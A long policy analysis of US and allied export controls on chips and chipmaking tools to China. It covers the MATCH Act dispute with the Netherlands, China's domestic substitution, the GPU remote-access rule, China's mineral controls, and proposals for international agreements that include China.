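ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that the United States has usually adopted stricter controls first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. American companies lost sales in the meantime, which caused much of the present dispute.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on the chips themselves. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. A year later Washington still allowed such sales case by case, although Nvidia had stopped making them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The allies had no say in the decision to allow sales, because there was no common rule whose loosening they could veto.

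### Bargaining, jurisdiction and exemptions

The coalition uses three methods in place of a common list and a vote. Governments bargain in pairs or small groups, as in January 2023. If bargaining fails, the United States can apply its own controls extraterritorially. It can also exempt countries whose rules match its own, as it did with quantum computers when Russia blocked common controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

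The main extraterritorial tool is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims control over foreign-made items produced with certain American technology or software. A separate rule covers foreign items that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and for some items any such part is enough. ChinaTalk notes that all the equipment in question, from ASML's lithography machines to Tokyo Electron's etchers, relies on some American technology. In theory, Washington could fine a company that ignored the Foreign Direct Product Rule, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

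In December 2024 the United States applied this approach to a wide range of foreign-made tools bound for particular Chinese plants, but exempted tools from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. Tools from South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore were not exempt. The exemption rewarded governments that had their own controls, but the United States alone decided which countries qualified, and it could withdraw the exemption.

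The allies' own laws were not written for restricting chips to China. EU law allows a member state to require licences for items outside the common list on grounds of public security, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023. The Dutch government, not the European Commission, grants or refuses ASML's licences. This power is harder to apply to maintenance, because the EU's rules on technical assistance mainly concern listed goods meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in countries under an arms embargo. A general ban on servicing machines in Chinese factories might therefore need new national law.

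Japan added its 23 items under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which lets the government control exports to protect international peace and security. The rule names no country, but it requires individual licences for most destinations, including China, and simpler paperwork for friendly ones. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors but belongs to none of the four supplier groups. It can still license exports under its own law, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, two of China's most important chip companies, to its list of restricted buyers.

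### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is the closest thing the allies have to a club. Gore-Langton describes its purpose as coordinating chip and AI supply chains and reducing reliance on China. Members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, when the European Commission also joined. The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said it was crucial to join in coordination with European partners.

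The founding declaration states political intent and does not oblige anyone to control exports. It covers secure supply chains, joint investment and the protection of sensitive technology, but contains no control list, licensing rule or penalty. The group's membership also suits a different purpose from export control, since Qatar and the Emirates can offer capital and energy for data centres but make no chipmaking tools.

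The Dutch signature shows how little the declaration requires. Sjoerdsma signed it during a visit to Washington that was mainly to argue against a bill restricting ASML's sales. The Dutch cabinet hoped that joining would present it as a reliable partner and help persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. Pax Silica could become a place to negotiate controls, since most of the important governments attend, but so far the hard bargaining has taken place elsewhere.

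### What the MATCH Act would require

The bill that Sjoerdsma opposed is the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate in April 2026. It would set a deadline for allies to match US controls, replacing the informal practice in which the United States moves first and waits for them to follow.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese plants to be covered. They would start talks with every allied country that makes such equipment. After 150 days, they would have to certify for each country either that it had adopted matching controls or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially undermine American security. In the second case, the Commerce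 Department would have to impose American controls on that country's exports. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally taking concrete steps to comply.

Countrywide controls would stop sales of the listed equipment to anywhere in China, except existing plants that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's. A second set of controls, on particular plants, would cover almost any item containing American technology. These plants include all Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips and every facility of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The second set would also apply to Chinese toolmakers and the companies that run joint ventures or joint research with them.

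The Senate text lists all deep ultraviolet immersion machines, without the performance limits that exempt some models today. It also lists three types of tool used largely for memory and for connections inside chips. Officials would add to this minimum list any equipment that China cannot yet make for itself. The test is whether Chinese companies could meet 75 per cent of demand in China and the other target countries with tools that leading foreign chipmakers would be just as willing to use. This formal test of outside supply is based on conditions on the day the act becomes law, so later Chinese progress might not remove an item.

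Servicing is as important as sales because China already owns hundreds of ASML machines, which need spare parts, calibration and software updates to keep running. The Senate's definition of servicing covers installation, repair, training, troubleshooting and advice, in person or by remote connection. Any of this at the listed plants would require a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

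The versions of the bill differ on how hard to push.

| | House bill, 2 April | House substitute, April | Senate bill, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| American rule on servicing at listed plants | Licence, normally refused | Licence required | Licence, normally refused |
| Expires after | 5 years | 5 years | No date |

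The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) was the strictest about equipment because it presumed that three categories of tools belonged on the list. Its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, then offered a milder replacement in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The amendment left officials to identify most of the equipment and plants, but specified how they could apply the controls to foreign companies. They could restrict the use of essential American components, such as the light sources in lithography machines, or remove allies' current exemptions. They would also write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties.

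Under the MATCH Act, an ally that later adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted. If it then weakened its controls, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. The House substitute counts lenient licensing as weakening. The United States would therefore judge its allies' licensing decisions, which the supplier groups leave to each government.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. In July lawmakers had moved to put it and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed, and that they expected to release the text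 within days. Both chambers still had to vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so including a measure in it greatly improves that measure's chances.

The negotiated version reportedly gives allies 150 days, as in the Senate bill, but softens the rule on servicing. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China, instead of being banned outright from doing so. The value of this concession depends on how often the American government would grant permission.

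### The case for the bill

The sponsors argue that uneven controls hurt American companies without stopping China. If Lam Research cannot sell to a Chinese plant but a Japanese rival can, the plant still gets its tool and Lam loses income it would have spent on research. Senate Democrats presented the bill as a way to make competition fairer by applying the same controls to American and allied companies. According to an endorsement published by the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the lead sponsor in the Senate, keeping the lead over China in AI chips requires America and its friends to "be on the same page". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, also supports the bill as a way to close gaps in the controls.

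The sponsors' argument, which echoes the Zangger Committee's concern about fair competition, is strong for etching and deposition tools, where American and Japanese companies compete directly. It is weaker for immersion lithography machines, because no American company makes them, so a Dutch refusal to sell them would bring the United States no sales. The case for restricting these machines has to be that they help China make advanced chips, and the cost of restricting them falls mostly on the Netherlands.

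Many supporters also say they would prefer agreement. The Senate text calls a diplomatic deal, including positive incentives for allies, the "best and most sustainable path to alignment", but it does not specify or fund those incentives. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also argue that the United States must rally its partners.

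### What the allies stand to lose

ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which cites the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. Gore-Langton reports the same newspaper's estimate that the machines targeted by the bill account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue. Faisal gives the same fraction for all of ASML's sales to China. The $9 billion is therefore probably close to an upper limit, which ASML would reach only if it lost nearly all its Chinese business. Foreign-owned plants in China could keep buying under the Senate text, and the softer servicing rule might preserve some maintenance income.

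Losses could spread beyond ASML. Gore-Langton warns that ending maintenance could stall a large part of global chip production, because Chinese plants supply many of the ordinary chips in cars and appliances. The listed companies make these chips as well as advanced ones, so a rule that covers every facility they own affects both kinds.

The Dutch government's objection is partly about money and partly about who decides Dutch policy. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicising a quarrel among the allies, but the statement fits the rest of the Dutch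 campaign. Sjoerdsma's immediate aim was to have the act removed from the defence bill.

Dutch lawmakers made a more strategic argument. They warned Congress in a letter that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The warning is plausible, because ASML spends part of its income from China on developing new machines. But ASML's other customers are buying heavily for the AI boom, and a company with a monopoly on the best machines would probably survive losing its Chinese sales.

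France has sided openly with the Dutch. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposed restrictions "extremely unwise" beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The European Commission and major EU powers also backed the Dutch effort, and Brussels was considering how it might retaliate, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Germany also has a stake because a fall in ASML's sales would hurt Zeiss and Trumpf, but it is unclear how far Berlin would go in a confrontation with Washington.

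The EU's legal options are limited. EU law forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, and in 2018 the EU extended that law to protect trade with Iran. Most large companies left Iran anyway because they needed the American market more. ASML would face the same choice with more to lose, because it makes parts in the United States and sells to Intel and Micron.

Japan's position is harder to determine. Tokyo Electron is as exposed as ASML to the rules on plants and servicing, and Nikon also makes immersion machines. But Japan competes with American toolmakers more directly than the Netherlands does, so it is the main target of the fairness argument. It also relies on the United States for defence against China. These pressures make a quiet agreement more likely, with Japan tightening its own rules and keeping its exemption.

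### Pressure in place of consensus

The chip coalition keeps Russia and China out, as the Australia Group does, but settles disagreements differently from either supplier group.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Chip coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Russia and China take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides what to control? | All members, by consensus | All members, by consensus | Each government, under American pressure |
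| What can a reluctant member do? | Block the rule for everyone | Block the rule for everyone | Refuse to match it and risk American controls |
| Who judges licensing? | Each government | Each government | Each government now; the United States in part under the MATCH Act |

The coalition restricting chips to China is closer in purpose to CoCom, but any CoCom member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc, while the MATCH Act would give that power only to the United States.

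The threat works by making refusal less attractive. Unlike the reluctant state in Gilligan's example, the Netherlands cannot stop the rule by refusing, since the United States could restrict ASML's sales whether the Dutch agree or not. Suppose an ally would lose sales worth *S* by matching the American rule. If it refuses, there is a chance *p* that the United States acts, in which case the ally loses the same sales and suffers a further penalty, *F*. Matching the rule is cheaper if

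*p* > *S* / (*S* + *F*)

If *S* is $9 billion and the penalty is also $9 billion, the ally should give in once it thinks the United States will probably act. If the penalty is $27 billion, a one-in-four chance is enough. These penalties are invented, and the formula leaves out both sovereignty, which may make a government refuse even at a loss, and the ally's own interest in slowing China's military, which makes agreement easier.

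The largest penalties are the least credible because they would also hurt American companies. If the United States cut ASML off from American parts, Intel, Micron and the Taiwanese plants that make Nvidia's chips would soon stop getting ASML's machines. Smaller penalties, such as fines or limits on particular shipments, would do less damage at home and are therefore more credible.

The record from 2022 to 2024 suggests that US pressure can replace consensus in deciding what to control. Washington obtained Dutch and Japanese controls within a year, faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on its enrichment rules, and the Dutch later took over a control that the United States had first imposed unilaterally. But the US demands were fairly narrow. The Dutch and Japanese governments could present the results as their own national security policy, and ASML kept most of its Chinese business.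 The MATCH Act contains broader demands and a public deadline, which make it politically harder for a Dutch minister to be seen to comply.

Pressure works less well for enforcement. Dutch and Japanese officials inspect shipments, question exporters and know their own companies. Without their help, American agencies would struggle to police thousands of service visits and software updates. Governments that resent a rule can enforce it halfheartedly and share less information. Trust has already suffered. In June 2026 American officials accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence for the claim. The Australia Group's members would normally examine such a suspicion in a closed meeting.

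Companies can also respond by designing American parts out of their products. This would be slow and expensive for lithography but easier for simpler tools. The rule that covers any tool containing chips made with American technology is meant to prevent this. Each successful replacement would reduce the leverage that holds the coalition together.

None of this has yet caused an ally to drop a control. The Netherlands still refuses to let China have the most advanced machines, joined Pax Silica during the dispute, and accepted two rounds of new EU controls. It objects to the American claim to decide for it and to the size of the next step. A deal within the 150 days, with some compensation or a guaranteed exemption, would probably leave the coalition stronger than it is now. If the United States imposed its rules on ASML over the objections of the Dutch, French and European authorities, the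 formal controls might still be tighter, but the United States would have to enforce more of them alone.

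## What changes when the excluded producer is also the target

The chip controls target China's own military and AI industry, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group mostly try to keep dangerous goods from third countries and terrorists. Russia and China can share the weapons groups' purpose, because they too are less safe when another state acquires nuclear or chemical weapons. But China has no reason to join a control against itself, and under a consensus rule it could veto every entry on the list, so an inclusive group in the earlier model would control nothing.

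Leaving China out of the existing controls is therefore easy to justify. It is harder to say how long those controls can work against a country with such a large industry, and whether governments should bring China into a separate agreement on AI hardware.

### What China can already make

With chemicals, the worry is that a third country might buy from China what Australia Group members refuse to sell. With chips, China is both the buyer and the outside supplier, so the first thing to estimate is how much of its own demand China can meet.

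| Product | Chinese production | Share of its own needs China can meet | Sales abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | A prototype that has made no chips | None | None |
| Immersion lithography | About 5 machines planned for 2026 | Very small | None known |
| AI chips | More than half of the units sold in China | About half by number, much less by computing power | Few |
| Older chips | Very large | High for many types | Large |

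Lithography is the weakest point. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun producing immersion machines, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130 a year, so even the 2027 target is about 15 per cent of that. Reuters' source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

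It may not be fully Chinese either. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about a machine from Yuliangsheng, whose engineers Aishengna has absorbed. The machine uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

Forecasts in this field are shaky. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out that news of the first production came a month later. Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still prove right, but the early start makes that look less likely.

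Extreme ultraviolet machines are much further off. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) reports that the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026. ASML's commercial machines use several hundred watts. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, but the experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the announcements may be partly an attempt to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

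China does better in other chipmaking tools than in lithography. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts its share of world sales in 2025 at 12.6 per cent for polishing tools, 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning, and 9.8 per cent for deposition, but 0.2 per cent for lithography. Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, where their share is larger. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese tools made up about 35 per cent of those installed in China's chip plants in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier. They accounted for only about 23 per cent of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), so they probably cost less on average and do simpler work. A plant needs tools for every step, so one full of Chinese etching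 machines still depends on ASML to print advanced chips.

China has replaced many of the AI chips it used to buy from abroad, at least by number. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to IDC market research reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of the same data, puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000, up 86 per cent in a year, and Nvidia's at 678,000, down 44 per cent.

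Unit counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because each Huawei chip does less. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, so Huawei can meet more than a twenty-fifth of Chinese demand. But Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds that Nvidia's chips still lead in training the most advanced models. Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers.

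Refusing to sell China older chips would achieve almost nothing, since it makes so many of its own. China exported about $160 billion of integrated circuits in 2024, although some came from foreign-owned plants such as Samsung's in Xi'an. Western governments worry about depending on Chinese supplies, and in December 2025 the United States announced tariffs on Chinese chips that start at zero and rise in June 2027.

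### Whether the controls speed up substitution

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned in November 2026 that the proposed American curbs would probably accelerate China's development of rival technology. The warning appears in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Fouquet and the newspaper both have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible. A chipmaker that can buy a proven foreign tool has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. If it can't count on foreign supply, it has to try the Chinese tool, which gives the toolmaker income and factory experience it can use to improve the tool.

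The recent growth of Chinese toolmakers fits this account. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that revenue rose by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026 at nine of the ten toolmakers listed on stock exchanges, though mostly without a matching rise in profit margins. YMTC, a memory maker that the United States has restricted since 2022, aims for 70 per cent of its tools to be Chinese, but Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, notes that its advanced memory still depends on foreign tools.

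Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-reliance anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a target of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, years before the American rules of October 2022. In 2025, after the United States agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, Chinese regulators still discouraged them from buying it. At the end of that year, Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese tools for at least half the equipment in new capacity. Looser American rules would not remove such requirements.

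Dohmen and Feldgoise's market-share data allow a rough test. If controls drive substitution, Chinese companies should gain most where the allies restrict sales. In 2025 Chinese companies gained share in several kinds of fabrication tool, many of which the allies control, and lost share in every major category of tool for assembling, testing and packaging chips, most of which the allies do not control. This supports the argument, but the AI boom could have produced the same pattern by raising demand for advanced test equipment from other countries. The rise in Chinese toolmakers' share at home has also been credited to a worldwide shortage of tools, as well as to American sanctions.

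Two kinds of tool fit the argument badly. In the five years to 2024, China lost share in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. American controls were in force for more than two of those years. China has also gained least in lithography, although it has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines since 2019. Controls therefore probably speed up substitution where Chinese companies already have a workable product, and do much less where the technology is very hard.

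A ban may be worthwhile even if it brings a Chinese alternative forward. Suppose, for illustration, that China would mass-produce good immersion machines in 2036 if it could keep buying ASML's, but in 2032 if it could not. A ban starting in 2026 would deny it new machines for six years. From 2032 to 2036, the allies would have neither the sales nor the ability to threaten a cut-off. The ban makes sense if they care more about denying China machines in the first six years than about keeping sales and leverage in the next four. People who expect AI to become decisive within a few years will usually choose the ban, while those who expect a long rivalry have more reason to keep China dependent.

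The choice also depends on which product a government withholds. Selling Nvidia's chips to China takes customers from Huawei, whereas selling lithography machines helps Huawei's suppliers make more chips. This gives some reason to restrict tools more tightly than chips, as American policy has done since Washington allowed sales of the H200. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said of this difference in treatment, "That doesn't add up", according to Ma. Even if the reasoning is sound, the policy lets an American company keep its sales while a Dutch one gives up its own.

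### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers could get round the chip controls more simply by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and using them over the internet than by making their own chips. As late as November 2026, Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, was reportedly looking for such capacity in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

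On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule to stop this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres serving those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

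"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites. A developer could still rent smaller, separate clusters, which would be useful for experiments but awkward for training a large model.

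The rule also covers a later change of use. An operator that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence before giving a Chinese company more than the threshold. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Like nuclear safeguards, the rule continues to apply after delivery, but no international inspectors check the data centres, so the United States must rely on what operators know and disclose about their customers.

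The reported effects are large but still mostly forecasts. Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could also delay rival Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model from its planned November release to early 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

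Z.AI's delay is also partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation. Chinese developers use this technique to train their models partly on the answers of stronger American ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to offset the chip controls. The remote-access rule and the companies' safeguards therefore reinforce each other, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Chinese developers are also adapting. Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters in late November and said its design matched models about three or four times the size.

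The rule affects countries that have never taken part in the coalition's bargaining. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that the chips will be diverted, but largely exempts American-owned customers there. Local data-centre companies lose Chinese clients and face paperwork that their American competitors avoid. According to The Business Times, Asian data centres were already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. If they succeed, their governments will have less reason to resist the rule.

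### China's controls on minerals

China has answered the chip controls with its own export controls. It produces nearly all newly refined gallium, used in radar and power chips, and most germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. It also refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets.

| Date | China's measure | What came shortly before |
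|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Requires licences for gallium and germanium | Japan and the Netherlands adopt controls on chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The United States controls more tools and high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | The United States raises tariffs |
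| October 2025 | Claims control over foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths | The United States extends its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October measures and the ban for about a year | The two presidents agree a truce |

The October 2025 measure copied the American method of extraterritorial control. It covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, and singled out advanced chips for case-by-case review.

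These controls won concessions. In July 2025 the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software it had imposed only weeks earlier, as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments. In the November truce it suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. Both measures were recent, and the main US controls on chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place. China's leverage therefore seems to work better against new restrictions than against old ones.

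The Netherlands had a similar experience with older chips. On 30 September 2025 it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The Netherlands had faced pressure from both sides within a few weeks, and no coalition rule required other allies to share its losses.

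The mineral controls have also given the allies a reason to work together, and Pax Silica began a month after the truce. China's controls encourage substitution too, since every threat to cut off gallium makes a refinery elsewhere easier to finance. But China can offer individual allies better treatment in return for restraint. Ma reports that in late November 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to restrict ASML further, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers reaffirmed the importance of their dialogue on export controls.

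The Australia Group has faced nothing comparable. China has complained about it at the United Nations, but has not withheld goods to make its members drop a control. China has little reason to do so, because the group's lists block few purchases by Chinese companies and China supports their main purpose.

### Including China for a different purpose

China can't share the aim of slowing its own AI industry, but it might share other aims. It already wants some control over where its AI technology goes. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but transferring the technology abroad or installing it on foreign servers would come under closer supervision. The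 motive seems to be national advantage more than preventing misuse, but the proposal would give Chinese officials much of the legal framework that a joint control would need.

Two proposals from 2025 draw on the nuclear precedent. In March, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that governments should track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, and that rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. In November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, published a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and monitors large groups of AI chips.

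Both proposals would need some version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's agreement on a list of goods and the conditions for selling them, though neither copies the group. The proposals differ in what they would require of China.

| Purpose | Does China share the interest? | Can others check compliance? | What would a veto do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow China's AI and military | No | Partly | End the control |
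| Keep AI hardware from terrorists | Yes, probably | Partly, through export records | Delay updates |
| Limit the most advanced AI training | Only if it fears the technology enough | With difficulty | Leave limits to go out of date |

The easiest shared interest to find is in keeping hardware from terrorists, but an agreement to do that might not achieve much. A terrorist group is unlikely to buy thousands of chips when it could more easily download a free model or rent computing power under a false name. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release their models openly, so an agreement on dangerous uses would have to cover models and cloud services as well as chips. That would affect a business that Beijing is trying to expand.

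A limit on training would address larger dangers but require much more of each government, which would have to believe that uncontrolled development threatens it more than falling behind does. The superpowers reached a similar view about the spread of nuclear weapons after India's test in 1974. No AI event has yet had that effect on both Washington and Beijing.

Verification is harder for AI chips than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect traces of enrichment, but the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one day and to answer customers' questions the next, with little outward difference. Very large data centres are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity, but smaller sites are not, and smugglers have already moved many chips.

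Chips could report their own location or workload, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. China would probably want to help design any monitoring device, and the United States would want assurance that China had not weakened it.

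The veto would do the most harm to a training limit. As algorithms improve, developers can produce a given level of ability with less computing power, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year. The members would have to lower it regularly. Under a consensus rule, either power could stop that by doing nothing, much as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can let a control list become outdated. One remedy is to tighten the limit on a fixed schedule unless all members agree to stop. A government would then need everyone's consent to loosen the limit, but it could still leave the agreement.

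### Deadlock with China, or a limit that cannot hold without it

The case against inclusion rests largely on Russia's record in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A member that expects a control to hurt it will use its veto, and China would lose more from chip controls than Russia did from the quantum controls it blocked. China could also use its seat to argue that the allies' restrictions break the spirit of cooperation. Governments that dislike American pressure might agree, and the discussion could move from preventing misuse to lifting the chip controls. Allied officials would say less about smuggling networks with Chinese officials in the room, just as Australia Group members would probably share less if Russia joined.

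The case for inclusion is strongest when members limit themselves. Export controls restrict what others can obtain, and allies can apply them without the target's consent, whereas a limit on AI training restricts what the members themselves may do. If the United States and its allies stopped at a certain level and China did not, Chinese developers would catch up and pass them. The gap is up to nine months, so this might take less than a year, though scarce chips would slow them down. Few American politicians would accept such a limit for long.

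Both arguments are right, but about different agreements. A group meant to deny China chips cannot work with China as a member, whereas one meant to restrain everyone has to include it. The chip controls could still help bring about a common limit, because they slow the country others fear will race ahead, and they give the United States something to trade. But the controls could also make a limit harder to reach, because if Chinese leaders think the real aim is to keep China permanently behind, they may treat any proposed limit as another way of doing that.

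### An agreement on two levels

Governments could separate the two purposes. A narrow agreement that included China would cover a few shared dangers, and the allies would keep stricter export rules among themselves. China's veto would apply only to the narrow agreement.

Chemical weapons controls already work somewhat like this. Russia and China belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Australia Group applies longer control lists without them, though it does not mainly target its members' partners in the convention. A closer parallel is the Cold War, when the Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from 1975 while many of its Western partners there restricted technology sales to it through CoCom. When CoCom's members tightened their policy after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Moscow did not renounce the nuclear guidelines.

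The parallel is encouraging but incomplete. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive for most of those years, so the Soviet Union had little to withdraw from. The two arrangements also covered largely different goods. Here both would cover the same chips, and China would have to help deny others a product that the allies refuse to sell to China.

China would therefore want something in return. Under the remote-access rule, the United States could, for example, license Chinese developers to rent more computing power in foreign data centres that accept monitoring, and withdraw the licences if the developers broke an agreed limit. Unlike exported chips, rented ones would not be in China's possession. The allies could monitor some Chinese training runs, and China would gain computing power that it can't yet produce. But Washington could cut off access at any time, so China would keep investing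 in Huawei.

The narrow agreement would have to state that it neither endorses nor forbids stricter national controls. Otherwise every new allied restriction would start a dispute about whether to continue the agreement. It should probably also begin with measures that require little sacrifice and are easy to check, such as reporting thefts of advanced chips or warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later the United States announced new controls on chipmaking tools and memory, and China did not withdraw from the understanding. But that understanding required no sacrifice from China and nobody could verify compliance, whereas an agreement to limit training would require substantial sacrifices from the first day.
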